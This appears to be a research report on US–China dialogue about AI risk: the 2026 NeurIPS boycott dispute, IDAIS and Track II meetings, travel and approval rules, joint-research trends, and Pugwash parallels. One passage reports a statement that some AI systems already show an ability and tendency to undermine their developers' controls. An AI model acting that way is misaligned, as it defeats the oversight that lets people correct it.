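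Scientists had reason to take CAST's statement more seriously than its wording required. The department heads who must approve a professor's trip could now cite it as a reason to refuse. A young researcher might also wonder whether a promotion committee would follow CAST's example, even though nobody had told it to.

A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior role in the review process, told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. This is one anonymous person's account, without numbers, of what colleagues intended in April, before the deadline. But it clearly describes self-censorship, because CAST had threatened only its own funding and these researchers feared for their careers.

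Another researcher, at a Chinese university, was still undecided and called it "a rather difficult decision". His co-authors worked in different regions, institutions and companies, and had different priorities. Such a team cannot easily compromise, because if a Chinese professor withdraws a joint paper, a foreign doctoral student may lose a publication they need, and if the paper goes ahead, the professor's name is on it.

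Lijun Wu, a Chinese research scientist on the 2026 organising committee, criticised the situation under his own name, writing on the social network Xiaohongshu that Chinese researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others" and calling for a more equal system of academic evaluation. The former area chair said national scientific bodies were also asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their conferences more competitive.

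Official credit may matter less than these accounts imply. Chinese universities use CCF's conference rankings in promotions and appraisals, and CCF recently moved IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, from its A category to B. Chinese researchers still sent more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI 2026, over 60 per cent of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). Leiphone concludes that people may overestimate the influence of CCF's rankings.

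The comparison has two weaknesses. Leiphone gives no date for the downgrade, so many authors may have written their papers before they heard of it. Also, the area chair's colleagues feared that a paper would look disloyal, whereas a downgrade only makes it less valuable.

### What happened by December?

CAST had not changed its position by mid-April, three weeks after the apology, and does not appear to have withdrawn its statement since. Abstracts were due on 4 May and full papers on 6 May, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*. Researchers therefore had to decide whether to submit while CAST's measures were still in force, even though the rule that had provoked them was gone.

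Nobody seems to have published a count of 2026 papers by country, which would show how many came from Chinese institutions. In *NeurIPS 2026*, an article for the computing company Nebius, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 main-track papers from all countries, about 49 per cent more than in 2025.

A rough calculation suggests that Chinese researchers did not stay away en masse. Chinese institutions made up about 40 per cent of author affiliations on posters at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, in April 2026. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) calls this consistent with its findings for NeurIPS 2025. If the Chinese share of NeurIPS papers in 2025 was also about 40 per cent, and the number of Chinese papers then halved, researchers elsewhere would have had to more than double their output in a year to reach 7,896 papers, which is hard to believe. The boycott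 could still have slowed the growth in Chinese papers, but the total does not show whether it did.

Some Chinese institutions took part. One runner-up for the best-paper award has authors from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California, according to *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). The organising committee includes a tutorial chair, Yisen Wang of Peking University, and a member from the Chinese company Ant Group.

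The organisers scheduled Tie-Yan Liu, the founding president of Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) says he is the first serving scholar at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to be invited to give such a talk at the main venue. It presents this as an achievement for Chinese research and treats his attendance as normal. The head of a Beijing institute would hardly have accepted if the authorities regarded going to NeurIPS as disloyal, though someone of his standing also runs less risk than a junior lecturer.

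There is no breakdown of attendance by nationality either. Sokolov and Kogan put total attendance at about 35,000 across the three cities, up from roughly 25,000 in 2025. They published that figure on the second day of the Sydney meeting, before Atlanta and Paris had opened, so it must be based partly on registrations or expectations.

### Boycott, visa or travel curb?

Even a careful count of the Chinese scientists in Sydney would not measure the boycott. Someone might be absent because CAST funding was no longer available, their university or a government agency had stopped the trip, or they had not received a visa.

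Visa refusals can keep many researchers in China from attending a conference even without a boycott. When IJCAI met in Bremen in August, 669 people had registered from China, more than from any other country, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer in the halls. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, largely blamed strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants.

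The three sites make Chinese attendance at NeurIPS even harder to interpret. The organisers asked authors where they wanted to present and then assigned each paper to a city. A Chinese author might therefore have needed an Australian, American or French visa, so low Chinese attendance in Atlanta would be weak evidence of Beijing's attitude to the conference.

Submissions would be better evidence than attendance, because sending a paper requires no visa or plane ticket. Somebody could compare the Chinese share of papers at NeurIPS 2026 with the share at ICLR 2026, which received its submissions before the dispute began. A drop at NeurIPS alone would suggest that the boycott reduced submissions, but would not prove it, because researchers who expected trouble travelling in December might have chosen another conference.

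Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research between China and the United States peaked in 2019, seven years before the dispute. A fall in joint papers at NeurIPS in 2026 could therefore be part of that longer decline, and the available data are not enough to separate the decline from any effect of the dispute.

### Does it matter for dialogues on AI risk?

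CAST's tools work poorly against small meetings about AI risk. Participants rarely publish a paper that a committee could refuse to count, and a foreign host may pay for their flights. Chinese academics already get little career credit for international contacts, so CAST has little to take away.

Private dialogues are easier to give up than NeurIPS. A machine-learning researcher has a strong career reason to submit to the conference despite official disapproval, while someone invited to a private dialogue usually has no such reason to attend. The subject of a dialogue is also more political. The fear of seeming "politically incorrect" could therefore keep more people away from a dialogue than from a technical conference, even without a statement from CAST.

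There is little sign that the dispute spread to senior-level discussions of AI risk. CCF was among the associations behind the April initiative on AI governance that CAST announced, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the IDAIS statement in London the same month. The scientific bodies that had called for a boycott objected to what they saw as discrimination against Chinese researchers, but evidently still wanted to discuss the dangers of AI.

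The American side of the case applies more directly to private dialogues. A US non-profit that organises one must also obey sanctions law, and may check its guest list with the same OFAC tool. If it treats every match as a ban, it will exclude people it may legally invite, such as an engineer from a company on one of the narrower lists. At NeurIPS, thousands of authors read the handbook, and the organisers corrected the mistake within four days. A private dialogue's guest list is usually confidential, so an engineer left off by mistake may never find out.

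## How do participants work within the limits?

Chinese scientists and their foreign hosts have kept meeting despite the approval rules, visa checks and sanctions lists, and some have publicly described how. They mostly present their methods as ordinary good diplomacy, so the link between a practice and the restriction it eases is usually an outsider's inference.

### The IDAIS meeting in London

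Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started IDAIS in October 2023. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped set up the first meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum was a FAR.AI project until it became independent in the second half of 2024.

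The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. In March, Heide had led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI, where Yao is dean, for a joint seminar on AI safety. Tsinghua University reports the visit alongside the London meeting but does not say that the two sides discussed the statement during the visit.

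Tsinghua released a group photograph and a list of signatories, but the organisers did not publish whom they invited, so outsiders cannot tell who declined or why. The participants drafted and signed the statement during the three days. There is no public account of who wrote the first draft, what the group cut, or whether anyone consulted an employer.

Tsinghua AIR posted the full text of the statement on 27 May, more than five weeks after the meeting. It calls the English version the original and the Chinese version the official translation. The statement describes its cybersecurity measures as "illustrative steps", which leaves some room for a signatory to support the general aim while doubting one of the measures.

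The schedules of earlier meetings are better documented. In Venice, the scientists based their statement on the first day's sessions, which covered early warning thresholds, verification and international institutions. On the second day they presented it to a group of policymakers, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the same order in Beijing, where the experts agreed on a text and then met senior officials and company heads. In both accounts the officials appear only after the scientists have finished writing, though neither account rules out earlier contact.

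| IDAIS meeting | Dates | Venue | Partner institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 31 October 2023 | Ditchley Park | None named |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | BAAI |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Not named | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

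### Choosing the place

Chinese scientists can attend a meeting in China without a visa or approval for official travel, even if they are under an exit ban. They can also bring people who would find it hard to go abroad. Four of the Chinese signatories in Beijing worked for companies, compared with one in Venice six months later. The numbers are tiny and nobody knows who was invited, but company staff may well have found it easier to attend at home. The foreign scientists also gained access to Chinese officials and executives, such as Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. In exchange, the organisers accepted China's rules on international conferences, which can include monitoring what delegates say.

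Meeting in a third country avoids both American visas and Chinese conference rules. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland because each has fairly good relations with the United States and China. Heide co-wrote that guidance, but none of the five IDAIS meetings has taken place in either country.

Singapore hosted an international scientific exchange on AI safety on 18–19 May 2026, which led to that year's Singapore Consensus. In Geneva, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in July and October 2023. The US and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources.

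Meeting on neutral ground means everyone has to travel, and Chinese academics still need their employer's permission and often a visa. Organizers can save participants a trip by meeting alongside a larger event. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS, for example, held their dialogue in Munich in February 2025, during the week of the city's annual security conference. A Chinese participant who wanted to attend both events would have to list them both in the travel application.

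Meeting in Hong Kong has a smaller advantage, which is that universities such as Nankai require less notice for trips there. The university must still approve the trip, and no IDAIS meeting has taken place in the city.

Joining online removes the need to travel. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued by video during the pandemic, and in January 2025 three of its Chinese participants spoke from China at a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Universities may still require approval for a video call, and participants miss the dinners and side conversations. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, thinks it survived the move online partly because the members already knew each other, an advantage a new group would not have.

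### Early invitations and a Chinese co-host

A professor flying to London on 16 April 2026 would have had to apply by 2 March under Nankai's rules. South China Normal University's 60-day deadline would have fallen on 15 February, two days before the Lunar New Year. The professor would have needed an invitation letter, a schedule and a budget before either date. Hosts inviting Chinese guests from more than one university should therefore send all these documents at least three months ahead.

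IDAIS was much vaguer in public. It announced on its website that a fifth meeting would take place in "early 2026" and asked interested people to get in touch for details. A host can send guests a full programme while telling the public very little, although a Chinese department may then post the invitation on its noticeboard.

Before the first rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, each side circulated memos setting out how it understood the topics. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful, because they showed that the other side knew the technology's weaknesses. A country that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety too. Writing memos in advance also spares Chinese participants from improvising on sensitive subjects, though neither side has said that this was the purpose.

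Poor preparation can ruin even an official meeting. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the US–China government talks on AI in 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda (Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026)). But AI moves so fast that a fixed agenda can become outdated before the meeting starts. If a new model comes out a week before, the people who most need to discuss it may only have permission to discuss the topics already agreed.

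Hosts can also plan around stricter local rules by not scheduling extra sessions. The South China Morning Post, citing a proposal by Jia Qingguo, reported that some institutes allow only two meetings a year with the same foreigners. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held 14 rounds since October 2019, or about two a year. That pace is probably a coincidence, but it shows that a series can last for years while staying close to the limit.

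A Chinese co-host handles much of the local work, including the application to hold a conference. It also means that Chinese guests are invited by an institution their employer knows. BAAI co-hosted IDAIS in 2024, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is also dean, did so in 2025 with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, worked with a Chinese co-host, the China-U.S. Green Fund, to hold talks on semiconductors, a more sensitive subject, as well as AI. They brought former officials, academics and industry experts to Beijing in October 2025 for four days of off-the-record discussion. Afterwards the two organisers published the participants' recommendations and the names of both delegations in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Participants can evidently discuss chips in Beijing when the right institution is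 the host.

The foreign organiser gives up some control in return for the Chinese partner's help. The partner has to answer to the authorities for the event, so it has good reason to object to a guest or session that might cause trouble.

### Speaking privately, behind senior people

A notice that contributors speak only for themselves, like the one the Singapore AI Safety Institute printed in 2026, lets a Chinese scientist discuss an idea without committing an employer or the government to it. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, sees this as one of the main attractions of Track II. Governments can adopt the ideas they like and deny any connection with the rest.

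The same deniability weakens the ideas. Participants may leave with an encouraging impression of a Chinese colleague's views, then see the colleague's institution do the opposite. Guest and colleagues advise hosts to make sure everyone understands how little influence some participants have over their own organisations, so nobody feels deceived later.

The widely used Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what, offers more protection. The Brookings–Tsinghua group was stricter at first and published nothing about its talks for a few years. Meserole says this took pressure off the conversations and helped build trust. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* gives another reason for the discretion, which was to help the two governments gain enough confidence to talk directly.

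Guest and colleagues think it would be neither possible nor desirable to hide participants' names from governments. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior US official who joined another Track II series assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because a report to Beijing would spread their ideas faster. Chinese participants presumably make the same assumption, so secrecy protects them much better from publicity than from their own authorities. It also prevents people outside the room from checking what the experts claim to have achieved.

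**Senior figures with official standing** may reassure a nervous employer more than any rule could. Brookings began its dialogue in 2019 by approaching Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who then chaired Tsinghua's CISS. She was still speaking at the twelfth round in Munich, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, described China's AI sector at a dinner there and took questions. A junior colleague might have found it much harder to answer them safely.

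A department head would plausibly worry less about a meeting that Fu Ying had joined, though no participant has said publicly that her presence got anyone permission to attend. Younger Chinese researchers, including He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, have signed IDAIS statements alongside her and Yao.

However, relying on a few famous people makes a dialogue fragile. Yao has signed all five IDAIS statements and Zhang at least four. If either retired or fell out of favour, the series would lose someone difficult to replace. Foreign participants may also mistake the views of this small group for those of Chinese scientists in general. CISS has partly avoided the problem by keeping a pool of more than twenty experts who meet among themselves, according to its deputy director, Xiao Qian. Many contribute to the project without attending every round.

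### Safe subjects and borrowed words

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that they were using the same words for different things. They decided to write a glossary of AI terms, which let them work on definitions when other subjects had become too difficult. For the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", they compared definitions that agencies in each country had already published. This produced two parallel glossaries, since the teams did not try to agree on a single definition for each term.

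Quoting published government definitions suits Chinese participants well because it reveals no secrets and doesn't require anyone to accept a foreign definition. It can still teach the other side something. According to China Daily, Dong Ting of CISS said at the January 2025 webinar that comparing definitions helped the group see where the two countries' ideas of risk diverge.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, had a similar experience in another Track II series, which he joined around 2020 and which later met in Thailand. The Americans and Chinese talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions.

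This approach makes progress slow. Brookings and CISS discussed definitions of their first six terms in February 2024, more than four years after their dialogue began. A year later they were working on over twenty, including "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". Definitions may prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but they reveal very little about what either country's systems can do.

Participants can speak more freely about invented cases. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in which either the United States or China could have been at fault for an accident with AI. This let participants discuss how to prevent a war without having to defend their own armed forces. On their first attempt, they discussed the use of AI with nuclear weapons, sooner than Schneider had expected. At in-person meetings, Americans and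 Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

The other Track II series did much the same with countries called "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". In one exercise, an AI weapon killed a foreign pilot by mistake, and the group had to work out how the country responsible could prove it was an accident. The weakness of such exercises is that they test no real system. A Chinese expert can agree on what Green-Land should do without revealing whether China would do it.

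Some Chinese participants openly recommend starting with easier subjects. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu consider social governance a more feasible topic than military security because trust between China and the United States is so low. Sun Chenghao of CISS advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share on military AI before attempting technical cooperation. His essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

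The Singapore exchange also kept to less contentious topics in 2025. It looked for technical research areas that experts broadly agree are valuable, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). This focus makes a text easier to support, but it leaves out many of the political choices that safety depends on.

**Official wording** also gives speakers cover. In the same CISS collection, Xiao begins with points Beijing often makes, criticising Washington's talk of "winning the AI race" and praising China's policy documents. She then proposes specific steps that many Western safety researchers would welcome, such as communication channels for major AI incidents and joint discussions on safety testing. Sun recommends treating cooperation on AI as a "global public good", the phrase IDAIS used for AI safety in Venice. He also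 assures readers that he is not proposing a "G2", a world run by the two great powers.

An outsider cannot tell whether Xiao and Sun use such language to protect themselves or because they believe it, and both may be true. American readers who dislike the opening may never reach the proposals. Hosts can look for phrases that both governments already use, and Siddiqui and colleagues have done some of that work by comparing official documents from the two countries.

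### Helping without signing

Some scientists take part in a discussion but leave their names off the result, as Zhou Bowen apparently did at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai.

Organisers can make it easier to work within these limits by issuing a statement in the chairs' names. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh issued a joint statement on the role of researchers in AI governance as co-chairs of a new international research network, according to Beijing Normal University. The other members did not have to sign it individually. The 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, attended by people from more than 100 countries and international organisations, also ended with a chair's statement, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces.

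A chair's text protects those who stay silent, but it gives the chair a lot of power over what the meeting appears to have concluded. It also carries less weight than a statement signed by respected scientists. A scientist who contributed an idea gets no credit for it and cannot easily object if the chair has described it badly.

### What hosts owe their guests

Foreign hosts usually face none of the penalties that a Chinese guest might, so they have a particular duty to avoid surprises.

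The first possible surprise is another signatory. IDAIS participants mostly know who else is signing because they have just spent several days together, but the list can still grow. IDAIS says Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting on its second day, when the scientists presented their statement, and she signed it. She was uncontroversial, but another late addition might not be. Hosts should show the final list to everyone on it before publication and allow people to withdraw without giving a reason.

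Every language version of a statement should also keep the wording the participants agreed. The English version of the London statement recommends that states "commit to prevention efforts", while the Chinese version recommends that they commit to making those efforts together. The difference is small, and Beijing would probably like it, but it changes the statement's main recommendation. A bilingual participant from each side should compare the two versions before publication. If a host needs to correct more than a typing error, the signatories should have to approve the text again.

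Participants find it harder to control how others quote them. After the Beijing meeting, Toby Ord of Oxford University said that there had been "remarkable agreement" on AI safety, as Silicon UK reported. He described the mood without exposing anyone. The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop was less careful, recalling that a Chinese official at one meeting had said weapons needed to be only 75 per cent safe, and had asked whether the cost of the remaining risk was "one dead American". The Chinese official may have been joking. DefenseScoop did not print the official's name, but others who were in the room could probably identify the speaker.

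A host should therefore ask for consent before anyone repeats a striking remark, even anonymously, or publishes a photograph. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing only some participants' names and saying that the list is incomplete, but a group picture on a university website would reveal the others.

Organisers can ask journalists to delay coverage. The Americans who described the Thailand talks persuaded DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over, because they wanted to "protect the process".

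### Does this care let Beijing set the agenda?

A critic could object that hosts let the Chinese government decide what scientists discuss when they invite people Beijing trusts, use phrases it likes and avoid subjects that would upset it. On this view, foreign hosts do the censoring, so Chinese officials don't have to. There is some truth in this, since nothing in the public accounts of IDAIS or the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue suggests that participants in either have spent much time discussing China's use of AI to watch its own citizens.

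According to the accounts, foreigners also changed what their Chinese colleagues were willing to discuss. In the series held in Thailand, the former US official said, the Chinese side preferred to begin with broad principles. The exercise about the dead pilot convinced them that principles would not be enough, and the group went on to draft standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the two sides took turns proposing scenarios. Schneider found the differences between the scenarios useful because they revealed which dangers worried each country most.

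These accounts come mostly from people who have spent years on the dialogues and want them to have been worthwhile, so the published statements are better evidence. In Shanghai, with two Chinese institutions as co-hosts, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their developers' controls, and called for international red lines that outsiders could verify. The London statement went against Beijing's enthusiasm for open models. If the Chinese government had fully controlled the agenda, it is very unlikely that it would have chosen either text.

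Chinese interest in AI safety began within China, before IDAIS existed. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and finds that international discussion and domestic priorities both shaped its later development. Chinese and foreign participants seem to have influenced each other.

American participants also have official contacts. The US team in the Thailand series met Pentagon officials before the talks and planned to report to them afterwards. Few useful dialogues would remain if contact with a government were enough to discredit one. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. With that many, no single meeting has to cover everything.

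The objection is much stronger against dropping a subject or accepting an official phrase than against sending an invitation three months early or asking before quoting someone, because only the first two can give Beijing a say over the content. Hosts should make those two concessions only when a participant asks for them, and should refuse changes to a text from anyone who was not in the room. They can also list in the published summary the important subjects the group did not discuss, so that readers do not mistake silence for agreement.

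## What do the limits cost, and whom do they protect?

A careful host can help Chinese scientists only if they come to the dialogue. Nobody has published a count of those who never get there. Organisers rarely disclose whom they invited, and people stay away for many reasons. Most claims about the harm the limits do are therefore inferences, although there are some figures for joint research.

### Who and what goes missing

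Staff of the leading companies are probably the most serious loss to these forums, because they train China's most capable models and see how those models fail. No known Chinese signatory of the statements on AI risk gave Alibaba or DeepSeek as an employer. Commercial caution could explain that, but legal pressure on companies has also grown. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes Chinese rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff abroad or giving "technical guidance across borders" in connection with prohibited exports. These rules should not cover a safety workshop, but the phrase "technical guidance" is broad enough that a company lawyer may want to check first.

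Young researchers have less protection than famous professors if they displease a department, and fewer ways to meet foreign colleagues outside these forums. Their absence does little harm at first, but in twenty years someone will have to replace Andrew Yao, and that person needs to be building contacts now. Organisers are partly to blame because they tend to want senior people.

Relying on a few senior professors also means getting second-hand answers. The dean of an institute may know less about why a safety test failed than the engineer who ran it.

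It is harder to say how much the limits slow the exchange of safety findings. Chinese and American researchers can read each other's papers, and Chinese companies release models that anyone can download. The limits are more likely to keep researchers from sharing unpublished information, such as a failed experiment or an early sign that a model is behaving dangerously. There does not seem to be a documented case of a travel rule delaying an important safety finding.

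The wider benefits of contact are easier to show. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's Beijing research lab introduced deep residual networks, which Bucknall and colleagues say greatly advanced the frontier of deep learning. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that DeepSeek and Alibaba had since changed practices elsewhere in the industry, and that separation would be "a massive loss". *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* reports a gap in impact between joint and separate work. However, strong researchers may be better at finding foreign partners, so the limits may have harmed the field less than that gap suggests.

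Governments also lose a source of advice. Jia Qingguo made this argument about foreign policy, and it applies to AI too. A Chinese official can read what an American laboratory publishes about a danger, but needs somebody who has met its researchers to judge whether they are worried about it.

### What happened to joint research?

American and Chinese researchers have written more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. The National Science Board (2023), which oversees the US National Science Foundation, counted 13,631 joint articles in data that begin in 2003. The United Kingdom and Germany, the top pair without the US or China, had 2,166.

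The longest recent series comes from Marina Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied papers in the Web of Science database. They date the peak of the US–China partnership to 2019 and divide the years since 2000 into four phases. Western countries led a single network until 2009, and China then rose to become a second centre. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021 despite growing political strain, and since 2022 the network has been splitting in two.

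Older counts are less clear. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also found a peak in 2019 but only a slight decline afterwards, and Perrault, a researcher there, could not say whether a lag in the data caused it. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research data, saw no apparent decline in joint AI papers. It was responding to a Japanese government analysis, which found that joint US–China papers across all fields fell by 5 per cent in 2021, while papers with authors from more than one country rose by 7 per cent worldwide.

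Other measures cover more than AI. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of critical technologies also puts the peak of US–China collaboration in 2019, according to The Strategist. Scientific American reports an analysis showing that US–China collaborations have slowly declined as a share of scientific articles since 2017. A separate count found that the number of researchers with posts in both countries fell by more than 20 per cent between 2019 and 2021.

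Joint work has declined from a very high peak, but a lot of it remains. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, summarises data on AI papers from 2000 to 2024 in the Dimensions database. China was still the strongest collaborator of researchers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

The best available series for AI safety is Bucknall and colleagues' count of papers by American researchers. China overtook the United Kingdom as their most frequent foreign partner in 2017 and kept that position through 2022. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it cannot show what happened as the restrictions tightened. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

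### Why the trend does not identify a cause

The 2019 peak came before many of the limits that might explain the decline. Peking University's webinar rules and the US visa proclamation date from 2020, and Order No. 841 and the NSF ban date from 2026. The China Initiative fits the timing better because it began in 2018, but papers take a year or more to write and publish, so even that match is rough.

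The pandemic closed borders just after the peak, and Marina Zhang told Scientific American that it had made the decline worse. Chinese science was also growing quickly, so researchers who once needed a partner in the United States may now find one in China. Authors based in China led 40 per cent of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York-based society, published last year, double the proportion in 2020, according to The Wire China.

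This growth can lower the share of joint papers even while their number rises. If Chinese researchers write 1,000 papers in one year and 100 have an American co-author, the share is 10 per cent. If they write 2,000 in a later year and 150 are joint, the share falls to 7.5 per cent.

A better test would compare institutions that a rule covers with similar ones it does not. The Section 1286 list has included Fudan since July 2026 but does not include Peking University. If Fudan publishes fewer joint papers with Americans over the next few years while the number at Peking University holds steady, the American funding bans will be the most likely cause.

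Joint papers are also a poor measure of dialogue. Two people can write a paper by email, and most participants in a private meeting on AI risk never write anything together, so the series would not show even a complete collapse of such meetings.

### The case for the limits

A court can punish an engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a competitor, but the competitor still has the method. Customs officers cannot search an engineer's memory, and the engineer might give information away by accident, perhaps just by looking surprised at a wrong guess. A government that believes AI will decide its economic and military position therefore has good reason to act before the trip. It cannot know which travellers will talk too freely, so it restricts all of them.

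Chinese officials also have reason to fear that other countries will recruit their scientists. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist who was convicted of hiding his ties to China, is now rebuilding his work in Shenzhen with resources he lacked at Harvard, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a lavishly funded AI institute in Beijing. Officials who have seen money and equipment attract scientists to China will expect other countries to try the same. Some of Beijing's critics share the concern about recruitment. The Australian institute's article opposes copying China's controls, but it suggests that Western employers consider "flight risk" and that governments consider cooling-off periods for people whose training the public paid for.

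Some limits may protect the travellers. Beijing reportedly fears that they could be detained at Washington's request. An engineer who shares that fear may welcome an official instruction to stay at home, because it gives them an excuse to decline an invitation.

The US government reasons in much the same way when it screens Chinese researchers as possible "non-traditional collectors" of technology, so neither government can call the other's fears absurd without contradicting itself.

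### Which aims require silence about safety?

The danger of detention depends on where a scientist goes, not on what they discuss. It is a reason to advise scientists against visiting the United States, and perhaps countries that might extradite them there, but it does not justify a fifteen-day approval procedure for a video call from Beijing.

Recruitment mostly involves jobs and long stays abroad. A recruiter could approach an engineer at a two-day workshop, but could also send an email. A government worried about losing people might reasonably set conditions on foreign employment, but it gains much less by keeping engineers out of a discussion about how to test models.

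Secrecy is a more difficult case because some safety work involves real secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note, for example, that estimating how much damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require describing that infrastructure in detail. If two rivals jointly build a tool for checking compliance with an agreement, one of them might also hide a flaw that lets it cheat. They could reduce that risk by developing the tool in public and paying people who find flaws.

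In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could likewise share a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, if the method revealed nothing sensitive.

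Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping commercial secrets, but they can protect them by instructing their staff and having them sign confidentiality agreements. Several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments that CAICT published. Their employees could discuss the purpose of those commitments abroad without describing any unpublished models.

Keeping scientists to the government's line is the only official aim that clearly requires control over the discussion itself. Officials could argue that without this control, foreigners will mistake a professor's opinion for Chinese policy, which does happen. Organisers can reduce the confusion by stating that participants speak for themselves. Strict control would make that statement untrue, as Soviet scientists found at the Pugwash conferences.

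### How Moscow supervised its scientists

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, and are named after the Nova Scotia village where 22 scientists first met in July 1957. Their basic rule, according to the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, is that people attend in a private capacity and do not represent governments.

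Soviet archives contain a different account. Lüscher (2020) found in *Party, Peers, Publicity* that the Communist Party's leadership approved all four members of the first Soviet delegation. Three were scientists from the Academy of Sciences. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially came as a translator and aide but monitored the meeting for the KGB. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the academy who had belonged to the Party since 1932, led the delegation.

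For the second conference, in 1958, the Soviet delegates received twelve pages of instructions covering almost every turn the discussion might take. They were to press for a ban on nuclear tests and mention Sputnik, which had just demonstrated the power of Soviet rockets. Later that year they had orders to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East. At the 1960 conference in Moscow, the Soviet delegation's arguments fully matched the Party's guidelines, according to Petrova (2025) in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*.

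The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn faced the problem of signing before the conferences began. Russell sent him a draft of the manifesto in April 1955. Skobel'tsyn's reply, approved by the Party leadership, was cautiously positive, but he asked to meet and edit the final text. Russell published it without Soviet changes, and no Soviet scientist signed. A Chinese scientist who receives a finished statement today, with a deadline for signatures, may face the same problem.

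Topchiev also knew how to avoid a question. When Russell asked him in October 1956 about the uprising in Hungary, he said that he had no Soviet newspapers available and that the English ones contradicted each other.

Supervision affected what the delegates told Moscow as well as what they told foreigners. Their reports stressed that they had kept to the Party line and defended it against the Americans. The public statement on the 1960 conference described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", while the delegation's internal report described quarrels from the start, and each was written to please its readers. In China, professors at Nankai must write a report after each trip, and they have a similar reason to emphasise whatever makes the next trip easier to approve.

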